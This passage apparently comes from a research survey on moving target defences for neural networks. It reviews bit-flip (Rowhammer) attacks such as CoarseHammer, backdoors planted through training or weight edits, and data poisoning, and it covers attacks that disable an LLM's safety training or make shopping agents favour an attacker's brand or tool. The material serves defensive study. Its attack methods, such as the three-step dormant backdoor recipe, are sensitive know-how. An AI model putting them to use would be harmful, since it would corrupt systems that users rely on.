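HammerDodger's monitor, which reloads the model when its scores on test images change too much, handled most of these cases. With a strict enough threshold, all three networks kept their original accuracy or lost very little. The two networks with more categories were also more sensitive, and one to three flips often triggered a reload. The results therefore depend on the monitor as well as the shuffle, and the defence would be weaker against an attacker who could hide the damage from the monitor.

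The simulation assumes that the attacker cannot move the important bits onto weak memory cells before the next shuffle. Flipping bits in software cannot test this assumption, because whether it holds depends on how fast an attack runs on real memory.

Tests of ObfusBFA gave a similar result. Its random dummy operations made carefully aimed flips nearly random, which lowered attack success rates and preserved accuracy. The adaptive attacker in those tests responded by flipping more bits. RREC, which rotates the bits within each weight, belongs to a group of defences that Gongye and colleagues consider effective but hard to use, because the owner must retrain the network.

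### Rotated weights in language models

Liu and Chen found that random flips can occasionally cause severe damage even in language models, which are much larger than these image classifiers. They gave every eligible weight bit in OPT-125M a 0.03% chance of flipping and repeated the test 500 times. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them the perplexity exceeded 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst case it reached 6,442.

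Each of these trials involves many flips, so to find the cause of the failures, Liu and Chen narrowed down the set of flips in some of the worst trials. They found single bit flips that could ruin the model. These flips were in weights that multiply an unusually large input, and Rotated Robustness spreads such inputs over many positions.

They tested the defence on eight language models against three attackers:

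- The weakest flips bits at random. Across 1,000 trials, none of the protected models tested failed.
- A stronger attacker can read the protected weights and compute gradients, but does not know how the defence was configured. This attacker flips up to 100 bits, choosing each with the search by Rakin and colleagues. Rotated Robustness withstood at least as many flips before the perplexity exceeded 100 as every other defence in the comparison.
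- The strongest attacker also knows the complete configuration and tries to recreate one of the single-bit failures. This took thousands of bit changes.

The last result follows from the rotation. To reproduce a failure caused by a change ΔW in one weight, the attacker has to change the stored weights by QᵀΔW. The matrix Qᵀ spreads the change over many weights, most of which need several bits flipped. A different set of flips might cause a new kind of failure, so the result does not show that every attack on the protected model needs thousands of flips. The 100-flip search tests for such failures, but by only one method.

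All three attackers can flip bits only in the 8-bit weights of the model's linear layers. They cannot alter the scales that convert the stored integers into real values, although corrupting one scale would change a whole group of weights. The tests also exclude the model's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), its normalisation layers and the defence's own stored data. Liu and Chen do not claim to protect these parts.

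Rotated Robustness does not rely on a secret, so it can still help against an attacker who knows its complete configuration. A shuffle, by contrast, fails if the attacker learns the current order in time to use it.

### The designers' choice of attacks

Apart from the student study, all these results come from the designers of the defences, who also chose and adapted the attacks. They had less reason than an outsider to look for the most harmful attack. The adaptive attacks on Aegis tried to corrupt every exit at once, and the adaptive attack on DeepShuffle was the original search with more candidates. An independent attacker might have started with the parts that the defence leaves fixed.

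Most of the tests also choose bits with the same gradient-based method, and the defences make those gradients misleading or out of date. For Aegis, the test attacks even resemble the training of the internal classifiers. Good results may therefore not hold against an attacker who chooses bits another way.

*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) exploits the attacker's search for damaging bits by adding a few deliberately vulnerable neurons to a network. These attract the attacker's flips, which makes the damage easier to detect and repair. The defence works well against an attacker who always picks the most damaging bits, but one who suspects a trap can settle for less damaging ones.

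Simulations can also overstate an attacker's power. Gongye and colleagues point out that it is difficult to reliably flip more than one chosen bit in a 4,096-byte memory page. The 8-bit version of ResNet-20 fills only 68 pages, so an attacker limited to one flip per page could make at most 68 flips. By that standard, a test with 500 flips uses far more than a small network is likely to face. But an attacker who does not need to flip particular bits can use any flips the memory allows, and shuffling the weights or hiding their positions would do much less to stop such an attack.

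## Bit-flip attacks on real memory, and an attack that needs no exact bit

On real hardware, an attacker can flip a bit only where the memory has a weak cell. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 137 flips on 49 pages of a desktop computer's memory. Of these, 74 turned a 0 into a 1, and 63 turned a 1 into a 0. An attacker who needs to flip one exact bit can use a weak cell only if it is at the right position in its page and flips in the right direction.

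The attacker also has to get the operating system to store the target on the page with the weak cell. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) managed this in 36 of 302 attempts, each taking several minutes. For their main experiments, they put the page in place with a privileged kernel module, which an ordinary attacker could not use.

Weak cells are becoming easier to exploit, at least on graphics processors. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, produced only eight flips in the four memory banks tested. But a single flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card (about 8 to 44 per million bits), compared with 16 per gigabyte in the earlier attack (about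 0.002 per million bits). A defence that relies on weak cells being scarce is therefore less safe than it was when Aegis appeared in 2023.

### Aegis on real memory

Wang and colleagues tested their defence, Aegis, against one attack on real memory. They used Rowhammer to carry out TBT, the backdoor attack on the final layer, against ResNet-32 trained on Tiny ImageNet. The attack flipped ten bits, six of them sign bits, all in the 256 weights that produce the score of a single label. The backdoor worked on 77.8% of images without a defence and on 2.0% with Aegis.

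The attack was not adaptive. It damaged the final layer and ignored the internal classifiers, whose answers do not depend on that layer. The test therefore confirms that an attacker can make ten precise flips on an ordinary computer and that early exits avoid most of the damage. It does not show whether choosing exits at random helps, because fixed exits might have done just as well. Ten flips are also a mild test. In the simulated attack on the same network, TBT could flip 50 bits and succeeded 28% of the time despite Aegis.

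### Where quantised networks are fragile

Aegis's designers attacked it only with methods that target particular bits. CoarseHammer, by Abumandour and colleagues, can instead use a flip at any bit of certain small tensors.

These tensors exist because quantised networks do not store everything in 8 bits. A layer adds up many products of 8-bit weights and inputs, and the total would soon exceed what 8 bits can hold, so the program keeps the running sum in 32 bits. It adds the bias directly to this sum, so the bias must use the same 32-bit format and scale. The normalisation weights in language models, which rescale the values passing between layers, are a similar exception. The official quantised files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 store these in floating-point form.

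The exceptions take up little space. In the six convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, 8-bit tensors held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits, and in the four language models they held more than 99.96%. A random bit flip therefore almost always hits an 8-bit weight and does little harm, which is why quantised networks have a reputation for resisting random faults.

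A bit flip in a bias can do much more damage than one in a weight. Suppose a layer's weights have a scale of 0.01 and its inputs a scale of 0.02. The running sum and the bias then both have a scale of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The worst flip in an 8-bit weight changes it by 1.28, so with an input of 2 it shifts the sum by 2.56. Flipping bit 20 of the bias shifts the sum by 0.0002 × 2²⁰, or about 210. In this example, flipping any one of 18 of the bias's 32 bits shifts the sum by more than the worst flip in the weight. The bias also affects every position in its channel, for every image.

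In ResNet-18, a single random bit flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in an 8-bit tensor had a median effect of zero. The median flip in a high-precision tensor also changed 54% of the values inside the network by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit tensor.

### What the attacker no longer needs to know

Earlier attacks use gradients to find damaging bits, which requires the exact weights and some test data. CoarseHammer needs neither. Flipping a given bit changes a bias by the same amount whatever its original value, so the attacker can expect damage without knowing that value.

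The attacker does need to know the network's architecture: the shapes and types of its tensors and how they connect. Abumandour and colleagues assume that the attacker can recover this by observing the running program or querying it, as other researchers have done. The architecture shows which tensors use high precision and how large they are. CoarseHammer prioritises the small ones and those that several operations share.

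This knowledge stays valid when the network is retrained. Abumandour and colleagues trained the six convolutional networks for another 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits at the start of each round. Four networks fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet-18 repaired some of the damage between flips, but its average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 16.4%. An attacker who uses gradients to choose bits would have had to repeat the search as the weights changed.

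In simulations where every chosen bit flipped, CoarseHammer reduced each of the six convolutional networks to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs, using up to 32 flips. The four language models failed in at least 81.5% of runs, using up to 64. They needed more flips because many bits in their high-precision floating-point weights hold only the less important digits. When the researchers instead spread 64 flips at random over all parameters, the median accuracy of most models hardly changed.

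### The chance of hitting any bit or exact bits

The main advantage of accepting any bit appears when weak cells are rare. Abumandour and colleagues calculate it for an attacker who has tested m pages of memory, in which each cell is weak with probability p. The victim's target bits, L in total, lie on C pages. If the attacker divides the tested pages evenly among these C pages, the chance that at least one target bit can be flipped is

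P_any = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

An attacker who needs r exact bits has to find a suitable weak cell for every one of them. The best case is when each bit lies on a different page. The chance is then approximately

P_exact ≈ (mp/r)^r

as long as mp/r is small.

A gigabyte of tested memory contains 262,144 pages. With 0.01 weak cells per million, mp is 0.0026, so the chance of placing one exact bit is about 0.26%. For 28 exact bits, the average number that a gradient search needs to ruin ResNet-20, the chance is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³. The chance of placing any target bit, by contrast, was between 94.8% and 100% for the six convolutional networks. An average of 35 biases per target page, or 1,120 bits, is enough for a chance of about 95%.

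P_any counts only the first flip, while most attacks need several. The formula also assumes that weak cells occur independently and equally often everywhere. Abumandour and colleagues therefore simulated whole attacks on memory with the same share of weak cells. CoarseHammer reduced the most vulnerable network to guessing in 84% of runs. The attacks by Rakin and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues never succeeded, nor did B3FA, which needs only some of the weights. The attack by Yao and colleagues flipped more bits than CoarseHammer at this share of weak cells, but its flips hit 8-bit weights and did too little damage.

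A moving target defence that hides a bit's position can make an attack on exact bits hopeless, but it does little against an attacker who can use any of hundreds of bits on the same page.

### The test against Aegis

Abumandour and colleagues then attacked ResNet-18 with Aegis in place, again assuming that every chosen bit would flip. Accuracy fell to chance in every run, after a median of six flips, compared with four without Aegis. The defence therefore helped less than in its designers' own untargeted tests.

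Aegis failed because most of the targets feed at least eight of the nine exits. The only undamaged exit Aegis may randomly select is the earliest, which uses the fewest of the network's layers.

Training the internal classifiers on simulated damage did not stop the attack. Even when the researchers repeated the training with CoarseHammer's own flips in place of the usual ones, the network dropped to random guessing in 99% of runs, although the median number of flips needed rose to ten.

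A test of another defence, Ranger, suggests why better training helps so little. Ranger limits each layer's output to the largest value seen on normal images. It left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six convolutional networks, because quantised layers already apply nearly the same limits. Flipping a high bit of a bias pushes a whole channel to its limit for every image, so the channel no longer carries information about the image. An internal classifier can learn to ignore a few such channels, but it cannot recover what they would have contained. Stricter limits on each channel lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the rate stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

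### The attack on a real server

For the full attack, Abumandour and colleagues used a server with two ordinary DDR4 memory modules. They bypassed the modules' standard built-in Rowhammer protection with known hammering patterns. The tested part of the memory had 37.4 weak cells per million. ASLR was on, and the attacker had no access to the model file.

ASLR made the positions of the target pages less predictable, but the fixed loading order kept them within a narrow range. Over 40 loads of ResNet-18, the pages with the biases appeared at 79 different positions in the sequence of requests, all within a range of 262. The attacker prepared 32 vulnerable pages for the most likely positions and hammered all of them without finding out which page held which tensor. An attack on a particular bias would have required that information.

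The table shows the median accuracy after these attacks. The first four networks classify CIFAR-10 images, MobileNetV1 detects people in photographs, DS-CNN recognises spoken commands, and the language models answer questions from MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy before | Level of guessing | Accuracy after | Average flips in target tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 3.0 |
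| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.2% | 11.2% | 11.5% | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 5.3 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.0% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 129.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 124.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 128.5 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 129.7 |

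The language models received far more flips because their normalisation weights fill entire pages, so almost any weak cell on such a page hits a target. The attack took 24 to 32 seconds once the attacker had found the weak cells. Some flips hit other data in the victim's program, and the program crashed in fewer than 3% of attacks on convolutional networks and in no attacks on language models.

### How far the result reaches

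CoarseHammer is an untargeted attack, while Aegis was built to stop targeted ones. The result does not show that an attacker could install a backdoor in a network protected by Aegis, or force a chosen answer for one image. Such an attacker must keep the network otherwise working normally, and a flip that drives a whole channel to its limit usually prevents that. The owner is also much more likely to notice a network whose accuracy has fallen to chance, and could then remove the damage by reloading the model from disk, at least until the next attack.

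The test against Aegis covered one network and did not use real memory. An attack on real memory would probably have worked too, because such an attack landed about 14 flips on average on the undefended ResNet-18, more than the median of ten needed against the specially trained version of Aegis. But the internal classifiers add tensors and change the order in which the program requests memory, so the attacker might hit fewer of the right pages.

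Abumandour and colleagues also argue, without having tested it, that HammerDodger and ObfusBFA would fail against CoarseHammer, because the attack does not depend on the positions these defences change. The argument is convincing for a shuffle that only reorders the biases within their tensor, since a flip at the same place would still hit a bias. It also undermines ObfusBFA's assumption that a misdirected flip is nearly harmless.

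However, HammerDodger also has its monitor, which should quickly trigger a reload if the model's accuracy falls to the level of guessing. An attacker could attack again after each reload, and the service might spend much of its time recovering, but it would not keep giving random answers unnoticed.

### Remedies

Abumandour and colleagues discuss one remedy that is also a moving target defence, which is to have Linux choose the next free page at random. Linux normally reuses the most recently freed page first, so an attacker can predict where the victim's data will go. Random choice would stop the attacker from steering the target tensors onto weak cells. It needs no new hardware, but it would slow the system and fragment its free memory more. It would protect every bit on the page equally, unlike shuffling the weights.

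Separating the memory of different programs would stop Rowhammer attacks between them, including those that aim for exact bits, and would need no randomness. ZebRAM leaves an unused row next to every row that holds data, so hammering one row cannot disturb another program's data, but this can take up to half the memory. Citadel keeps the data of different programs physically apart and uses 7.2% more memory on average.

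Some memory chips have built-in protection that refreshes rows that seem to be under attack, but attackers have found patterns that evade it. Newer DDR5 designs can count how often each row is activated, which should be harder to evade. A measure that only makes weak cells rarer helps less against CoarseHammer than against other attacks, as the placement formulas predict.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair a single flip and detect two. NVIDIA recommends it as a defence against Rowhammer on its graphics cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000 card with error correction switched on. Each error makes the card unusable until someone resets it. They also used multiple flips to take control of the system, which was possible because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error it cannot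 repair.

Many existing integrity checks cover only the weights, or only the layers that a gradient search would choose. Extending the checks to the high-precision tensors seems an obvious step. These tensors occupied only 9 to 124 memory pages in the six convolutional networks, and this concentration makes them easy to copy and compare, as well as attractive to an attacker.

### Exact flips in language models and agents

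Other recent attacks on language models still choose exact bits, but they can do subtler damage. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, cite one earlier attack that cripples the Qwen3-14B model with a single flip and another that disables a model's safety training with fewer than 25. Their own attack uses fewer than 50 flips to make a model give a chosen wrong answer to selected questions while mostly preserving its other answers. One altered model named William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States.

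Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping one chosen bit reduced a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, and that the flip took as little as 31.7 seconds. They describe the attack as remote, although the attacker must run a program on the victim's computer.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as search engines or online shops, so an attacker has more to manipulate than a single answer. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker flip up to 50 bits in a shopping agent's model. When the user's request contained a certain ordinary word, such as "sneakers", the agent recommended the attacker's chosen brand in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the model. In another experiment, the flips made an agent use a tool of the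 attacker's choice without changing its final answer, with a success rate of 67% to 100%.

That paper, whose lead author also led the work on Aegis, concludes that Aegis does not suit these agents because it changes the structure of convolutional networks. The researchers instead tried protecting the most important bits, assuming that the defender knew exactly which ones the attack would choose. With 100 such bits protected, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because it found others that worked almost as well. Defences such as DNN-Defender, which protect a list of bits found by running the attack in advance, may have the same weakness.

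These attackers know all the weights and choose precise targets, so shuffling the weights could in principle mislead them. CoarseHammer shows that shuffling is of limited use against an attacker who only wants to cause a failure. Another problem is that some attacks do not alter the weights at all.

One such attack is JITterFlip, in which Wang and colleagues flipped a single bit in the program code that prepares work for the graphics processor. The attacker needs to know the widely used PyTorch software but nothing about the model. In real Rowhammer attacks on four language models, some flips produced gibberish. Others left the answers intact but made them 97 to 125 times slower, taking between 76 and 107 seconds instead of about one. Two defences that protect weights made no meaningful difference. HammerDodger's monitor would also miss the slowdown, because the answers are intact.

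BlockJack attacks the table that a language-model server uses to track which blocks of memory hold each request's intermediate results. One flipped bit in the table can make a request read another user's blocks. Wang and colleagues leaked information from another user's request three times in ten real Rowhammer campaigns of up to 90 minutes each, and altered another user's answer eight times in ten more. These campaigns relied on the kernel module and paused the server during hammering, so they are better evidence of what a flip can do than of how easily an attacker could cause one.

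Shuffling the weights would not protect this table. The makers of two affected programs, vLLM and Sonar, wrote patches that keep a second record of the assigned blocks and check the table against it before each use. The patches slow the server somewhat, but in tests they rejected every corrupted entry.

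## Experiments with poisoned models and backdoors

Moving the weights does not hinder an attacker who has planted a backdoor during training, but taking the answer from an internal classifier might, if the backdoor affects only some of the exits.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of random exits on a network trained on poisoned data. The available evidence comes from networks with fixed exits. Wang and colleagues tested Aegis only against backdoors that an attacker plants in an already trained network by flipping bits.

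### A backdoor that acts late in the network

The most encouraging result comes from Kaya and colleagues, who added six internal classifiers to a backdoored VGG-16 network that classified CIFAR-10 images. The trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner of an image, made the network answer "dog". The network was 92% accurate on ordinary images, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

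Kaya and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the internal classifiers. They then measured how often the exits correctly labelled images containing the trigger.

| Exit | Position in the network's computation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth internal classifier | about 60% | 87% |
| Fifth internal classifier | about 75% | 76% |
| Sixth internal classifier | about 90% | 38% |
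| Final layer | 100% | 12% |

Before the fourth internal classifier, the trigger had very little effect. The early and middle layers still led to the right answer, but the last few layers changed it to "dog". Kaya and colleagues see this as overthinking.

Early exits can therefore avoid much of the damage. When the network stopped at the first exit with a confidence above 0.8, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 12% to 84%, and the share labelled "dog" fell from 98% to 17%. Some of that 17% were probably real dogs. The test must have included images of dogs, because the original 12% and 98% add up to more than 100%, and dogs make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. The backdoor may therefore have worked on as few as 7% of the images.

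Random exits might have done worse. Suppose an image with the trigger first passes the confidence threshold at exit 4, which still classifies it correctly, and exits 5 to 7 confidently classify it as "dog". A network with fixed exits always stops at exit 4. If the network instead draws three of its seven exits at random, as Aegis might, 19 of the 35 possible draws leave out exit 4 but include a later one, so the output is "dog" 54% of the time.

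The result covers one network, one set of images and one trigger. It may also depend on which images the owner uses to train the internal classifiers. Early layers can easily detect a white square, so internal classifiers trained on poisoned images could also learn the backdoor.

Kaya and colleagues also propose comparing the exits instead of relying on the first confident one. Their confusion score for an input x is

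Σᵢ ‖F_final(x) − Fᵢ(x)‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the final layer's probabilities and those of each internal classifier i. On ordinary Tiny ImageNet photographs, the normalised score averaged −0.29 for correct answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. A backdoor that acts late should also produce a high score, because the early exits and the final layer disagree. Calculating the score means running the whole network, however, which gives up the time that early exits save.

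### A backdoor that waits for the exits

An attacker who expects a network to be given internal classifiers can exploit them. *Mind Your Heart* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the buyer of a network adds exits to it. Two of the researchers, Han Qiu and Tianwei Zhang, later worked on Aegis.

The attacker takes a clean network and prepares it in three steps:

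1. Attach temporary internal classifiers to the first 80% of the layers and train them on clean images.
2. Freeze these classifiers and adjust the network's own weights, so that images with the trigger receive the attacker's label at every temporary exit while the final layer behaves normally.
3. Remove the temporary classifiers and publish the network.

The adjustment in step 2 minimises

L_B + λL_S

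where L_B is the error of the temporary exits on a poisoned set of images, L_S is the error of the deeper layers on clean images, and λ sets the balance between them. Dong and colleagues used λ = 1.

The backdoor becomes active when the buyer adds internal classifiers, even if the buyer trains them on clean images. The altered hidden layers represent an image with the trigger much like an image of the attacker's chosen class, so a classifier trained to recognise that class will also assign the triggered image to it. The attacker does not need to know the buyer's training images or where the buyer will place the classifiers.

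Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three networks and four image sets, with a small checkerboard in the corner as the trigger. They also varied the position of the buyer's first exit, from the second layer to the seventh. The table shows the range of success rates for each network.

| Network | Before the buyer adds exits | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 0–1.8% | 80.1–98.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0–0.5% | 77.9–99.9% |
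| MobileNet | 0–0.7% | 40.5–99.8% |

The attack often worked better when the buyer left out the earliest exits. For MobileNet on a house-number dataset, it succeeded 40.5% of the time when the first exit was at the second layer and 99.1% when it was at the seventh. The earliest layers were apparently the hardest to corrupt.

A buyer would have struggled to notice the backdoor in advance. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and three detection methods failed to flag it. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that sends images to a single label and flags a network if its anomaly index is above 2. VGG-16 trained on traffic signs came close, with a score of 1.998. Further training on clean images left the backdoor's success rates between 53% and 99.5%, and a method designed to make a network unlearn its trigger left them between 47% and 99.9%.

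The detection tests covered only the network as the attacker published it. A buyer who repeated them after adding the exits might find the backdoor, because it would then be active.

These networks stopped at the first confident exit, but choosing exits at random would probably not have helped much. If an attacker corrupts the first 80% of the exits in a network with nine, seven are corrupted, so any draw of three includes at least one of them. That exit comes before any clean one in the draw, so its answer is final if it is confident. Internal classifiers help against a backdoor that acts late in the network, but the attacker can choose one that acts early, in which case the classifiers can be harmful.

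### Random noise on the weights

Noise also works against only some backdoors. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) made backdoors by editing the weights of trained networks, without further training. They looked for neurons that contribute little to ordinary accuracy but respond differently to the trigger. They then strengthened that response and connected the neurons to the attacker's label.

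To see whether noise would remove these backdoors, they added normally distributed random values to the weights and increased the spread until accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5%. At that point, the backdoors still worked on at least 98% of images with the trigger, averaged over five trials per network. Limiting the weights to a narrower range was somewhat more effective, but the backdoors' success rate stayed at 86% or higher.

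The attack resists noise because it changes a few weights by large amounts, and noise mild enough to preserve accuracy is too weak to cancel such changes. Hong and colleagues note that backdoors made of many tiny changes lack this resilience, so noise might remove them. Some moving target defences draw new noise for every input, but this should not alter the average result. If the trigger works on nearly every noisy version of the network, it will also work on nearly every version the defence draws.

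Randomness can replace the trigger. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that exploits dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons, usually only during training. The attacker keeps dropout on while the network is in use and trains the network to misbehave when particular neurons are off. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being off, two chosen neurons are off together for about one input in a hundred. The attacker can resubmit an ordinary image until this happens. An attacker who can predict the random draws by keeping track of the inputs needs only one attempt.

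This attack requires control over both how the network is trained and how it runs. It is still a reason not to trust a supplier's own randomisation, because a network can learn to behave differently under a rare random draw that ordinary tests are likely to miss.

### What shuffling can and cannot disrupt

Shuffling the neurons cannot remove a backdoor, because every output stays the same, but it can destroy malware hidden in the weights. Attackers can encode malware in small changes to the weights and include a program in the model file that reads the pieces in a set order and reassembles them. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) disrupts this by reordering the neurons, channels and attention heads (parallel units in a language model) once, when the model arrives.

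The main test used MaleficNet, which adds error-correcting codes so that the hidden malware survives noise, further training and the removal of some weights. In a layer with 64 channels, randomly reordering the channels gives each hidden bit a 1 in 64 chance of staying in place. The extraction program therefore reads nearly all the bits from the wrong place, where they are right only by chance. This produces far more errors than the codes can correct.

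Gilkarov and Dubin measured the effect of shuffling by the signal-to-noise ratio of the hidden data, which must be at least 1 for successful extraction. In four image classifiers and the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was between 1.3 and 8.1 before shuffling and negative afterwards for every piece of malware tested. The image classifiers' accuracy changed by no more than 0.002 percentage points. Adding enough noise to have the same effect on the malware reduced their accuracy to chance.

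Shuffling up to 40% of the weights was not enough, and shuffling cannot disrupt malware that fits entirely into the parts of the model that cannot move. The analysis also assumes that the attacker does not prepare for a shuffle. An attacker who did might sort the neurons by a property that shuffling preserves, such as the size of their weights, before hiding the data, and have the extraction program sort them again.

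*AI-MTD* (Gilkarov and Dubin) uses a similar idea to protect a model file in transit. The sender scrambles the weights and separately stores the key for restoring them, so someone who obtains only the file cannot use the model. Scrambling a 2,500-megabyte model took 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for encryption. The recipient's software detected tampering in all 129 altered models, but it did so with a digital signature and a checksum, which would work equally well without the scrambling. The paper explicitly excludes backdoors inserted during training, since a poisoned model that its owner signs and sends will arrive intact.

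Random shuffling has also been used to detect backdoors. One such method, *Randomized Channel Shuffling*, performed poorly in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), scoring 0.469 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models and 0.5 means guessing. The attack in that test exploits machine unlearning, which removes the influence of selected training data from a model, so the score may not apply to more common backdoors.

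### Voting among randomly chosen models

A defender with several separately trained models can hope that an attacker has poisoned only some of them. In *HybridMTD*, presented in 2025, Tahayori, Saad and colleagues train ten models, draw four at random for each input and take a majority vote, breaking ties at random. They say they found no earlier study of moving target defences against poisoning.

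They assumed the attacker had poisoned four of the ten models, in one of two ways. Label flipping gives half the training examples a wrong label. Feature collision alters training examples so that they resemble a chosen target inside the network, which should make the network misclassify that target. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), Twitter messages, records of network connections (KDD) and heart signals (MIT-BIH).

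| Attack and data | Vote of four random models | One random model | One fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, MNIST | 97.5% | 91.8% | 73.0% |
| Label flipping, Twitter | 63.1% | 33.9% | 36.0% |
| Label flipping, KDD | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Label flipping, MIT-BIH | 93.6% | 61.4% | 50.8% |
| Feature collision, MNIST | 99.0% | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Feature collision, Twitter | 64.8% | 54.7% | 61.8% |
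| Feature collision, KDD | 99.5% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Feature collision, MIT-BIH | 96.7% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The vote did best in seven of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But the fixed model was evidently poisoned, at least for label flipping, since its accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.3% to 73.0%. The experiment therefore compares a poisoned model with a pool of mostly clean ones. The feature collision results are also hard to interpret, because that attack targets particular examples and overall accuracy barely reflects whether it succeeded. On each of the four data sets, the paper also reports identical results for the vote of four and for one random model when there is no attack, which suggests an error.

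The most important missing comparison is a fixed vote of all ten models. Poisoning happens before the defence draws any models, so hiding which ones will vote does not hinder the attacker. Leaving some models out can even help the attacker, because the poisoned ones may then form a majority. Suppose the four poisoned models share a backdoor and all give the attacker's label, while the six clean ones all give the correct label. A vote of all ten is then always correct.

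If four models are drawn at random instead, 25 of the 210 possible groups contain three or four poisoned models. Another 90 contain two, and a random choice breaks the tie. The attack succeeds a third of the time on average, and the attacker can submit the image again after a failure. Under these assumptions, drawing four models would be better than using all ten only if most of the ten were poisoned.

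Tahayori and colleagues did not test backdoors with a trigger. Random label errors are easier to outvote than a shared backdoor, because the poisoned models may make different mistakes. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) states that attacks in which several models share a backdoor are underexplored. Module switching combines parts of different models into a new one, and the paper reports that it also withstands shared backdoors.

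### Randomness during training

A defender who adds randomness before training can guarantee protection against some backdoors. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) make many copies of the training set, add different random noise to each, train a separate network on each copy and combine the networks' answers. The noise partly masks the attacker's pattern, so a sufficiently weak pattern cannot change the combined answer.

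If the attacker has altered r training examples by the amounts δ₁ to δᵣ, the guarantee holds when

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R

where ‖δᵢ‖ measures the size of each change and R is a limit that the defender calculates. Below this limit, an input receives the same label as it would if the training data contained no trigger patterns, with high probability. The limit applies to all the poisoned examples together. If an attacker alters 100 examples equally, each change has to be ten times smaller than a change to a single example.

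This leaves out strong or conspicuous triggers, and training many networks takes a lot of computation. But the guarantee does not depend on keeping the random values secret while the system is in use. It comes from combining the answers of many networks, whereas a moving target defence usually picks one version at random and uses its answer.

Dividing the training data can provide a simpler guarantee. The defender splits the examples into parts by a fixed rule, trains one network on each part and takes a vote. Each poisoned example can then change at most one network's vote. If 30 networks choose one label and 20 another, four poisoned examples can at most narrow the result to 26 against 24. The guarantee holds for any trigger, but only for a small number of poisoned examples, and each network trains on less data.

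### What a fair test of random exits would need

Weak tests are common in research on backdoor defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers and found that 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

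These choices can make a defence look better than it is. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, and several defences that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, where they either left the backdoor active or ruined ordinary accuracy. When they repeated the same attack ten times on CIFAR-100, its success rate also varied considerably by chance for more than half of the defences. They recommend testing different types of network, data and trigger, repeating each experiment, and measuring the defence's effect on a clean model.

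For random exits, the type of trigger matters less than where in the network the backdoor acts. A fair test would include backdoors that act late in the network (like the one Kaya and colleagues used), backdoors in the shallow layers, and an adaptive attack that trains every exit to respond to the trigger. It would also have to cover cases where owners unknowingly train their internal classifiers on poisoned data.

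Each of these networks should run with both fixed and random exits, using the same internal classifiers, to separate the effect of choosing exits at random from that of having more exits. The attack success rate should exclude images that already belong to the attacker's class, because they would inflate it. The test should also report how often the attacker succeeds at least once when submitting the same image several times.

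## Experiments with manipulated inputs

Researchers have tested randomised defences against manipulated inputs for longer than against bit flips or poisoning. Several early defences did well in their designers' tests, then failed when attackers took the randomness into account.

### Why randomness seems to help

The most common attack with manipulated inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in small steps, each following the gradient of the network's error.

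Randomness interferes with this in two ways. If the network makes a new draw at every step, the gradients point in different directions and the steps partly cancel out. If the attacker keeps one draw throughout, the steps add up, but the finished image suits only that draw and may fail on the next.

Averaging over many draws counters both effects. Instead of raising the error for a single draw, the attacker looks for a change Δ that maximises

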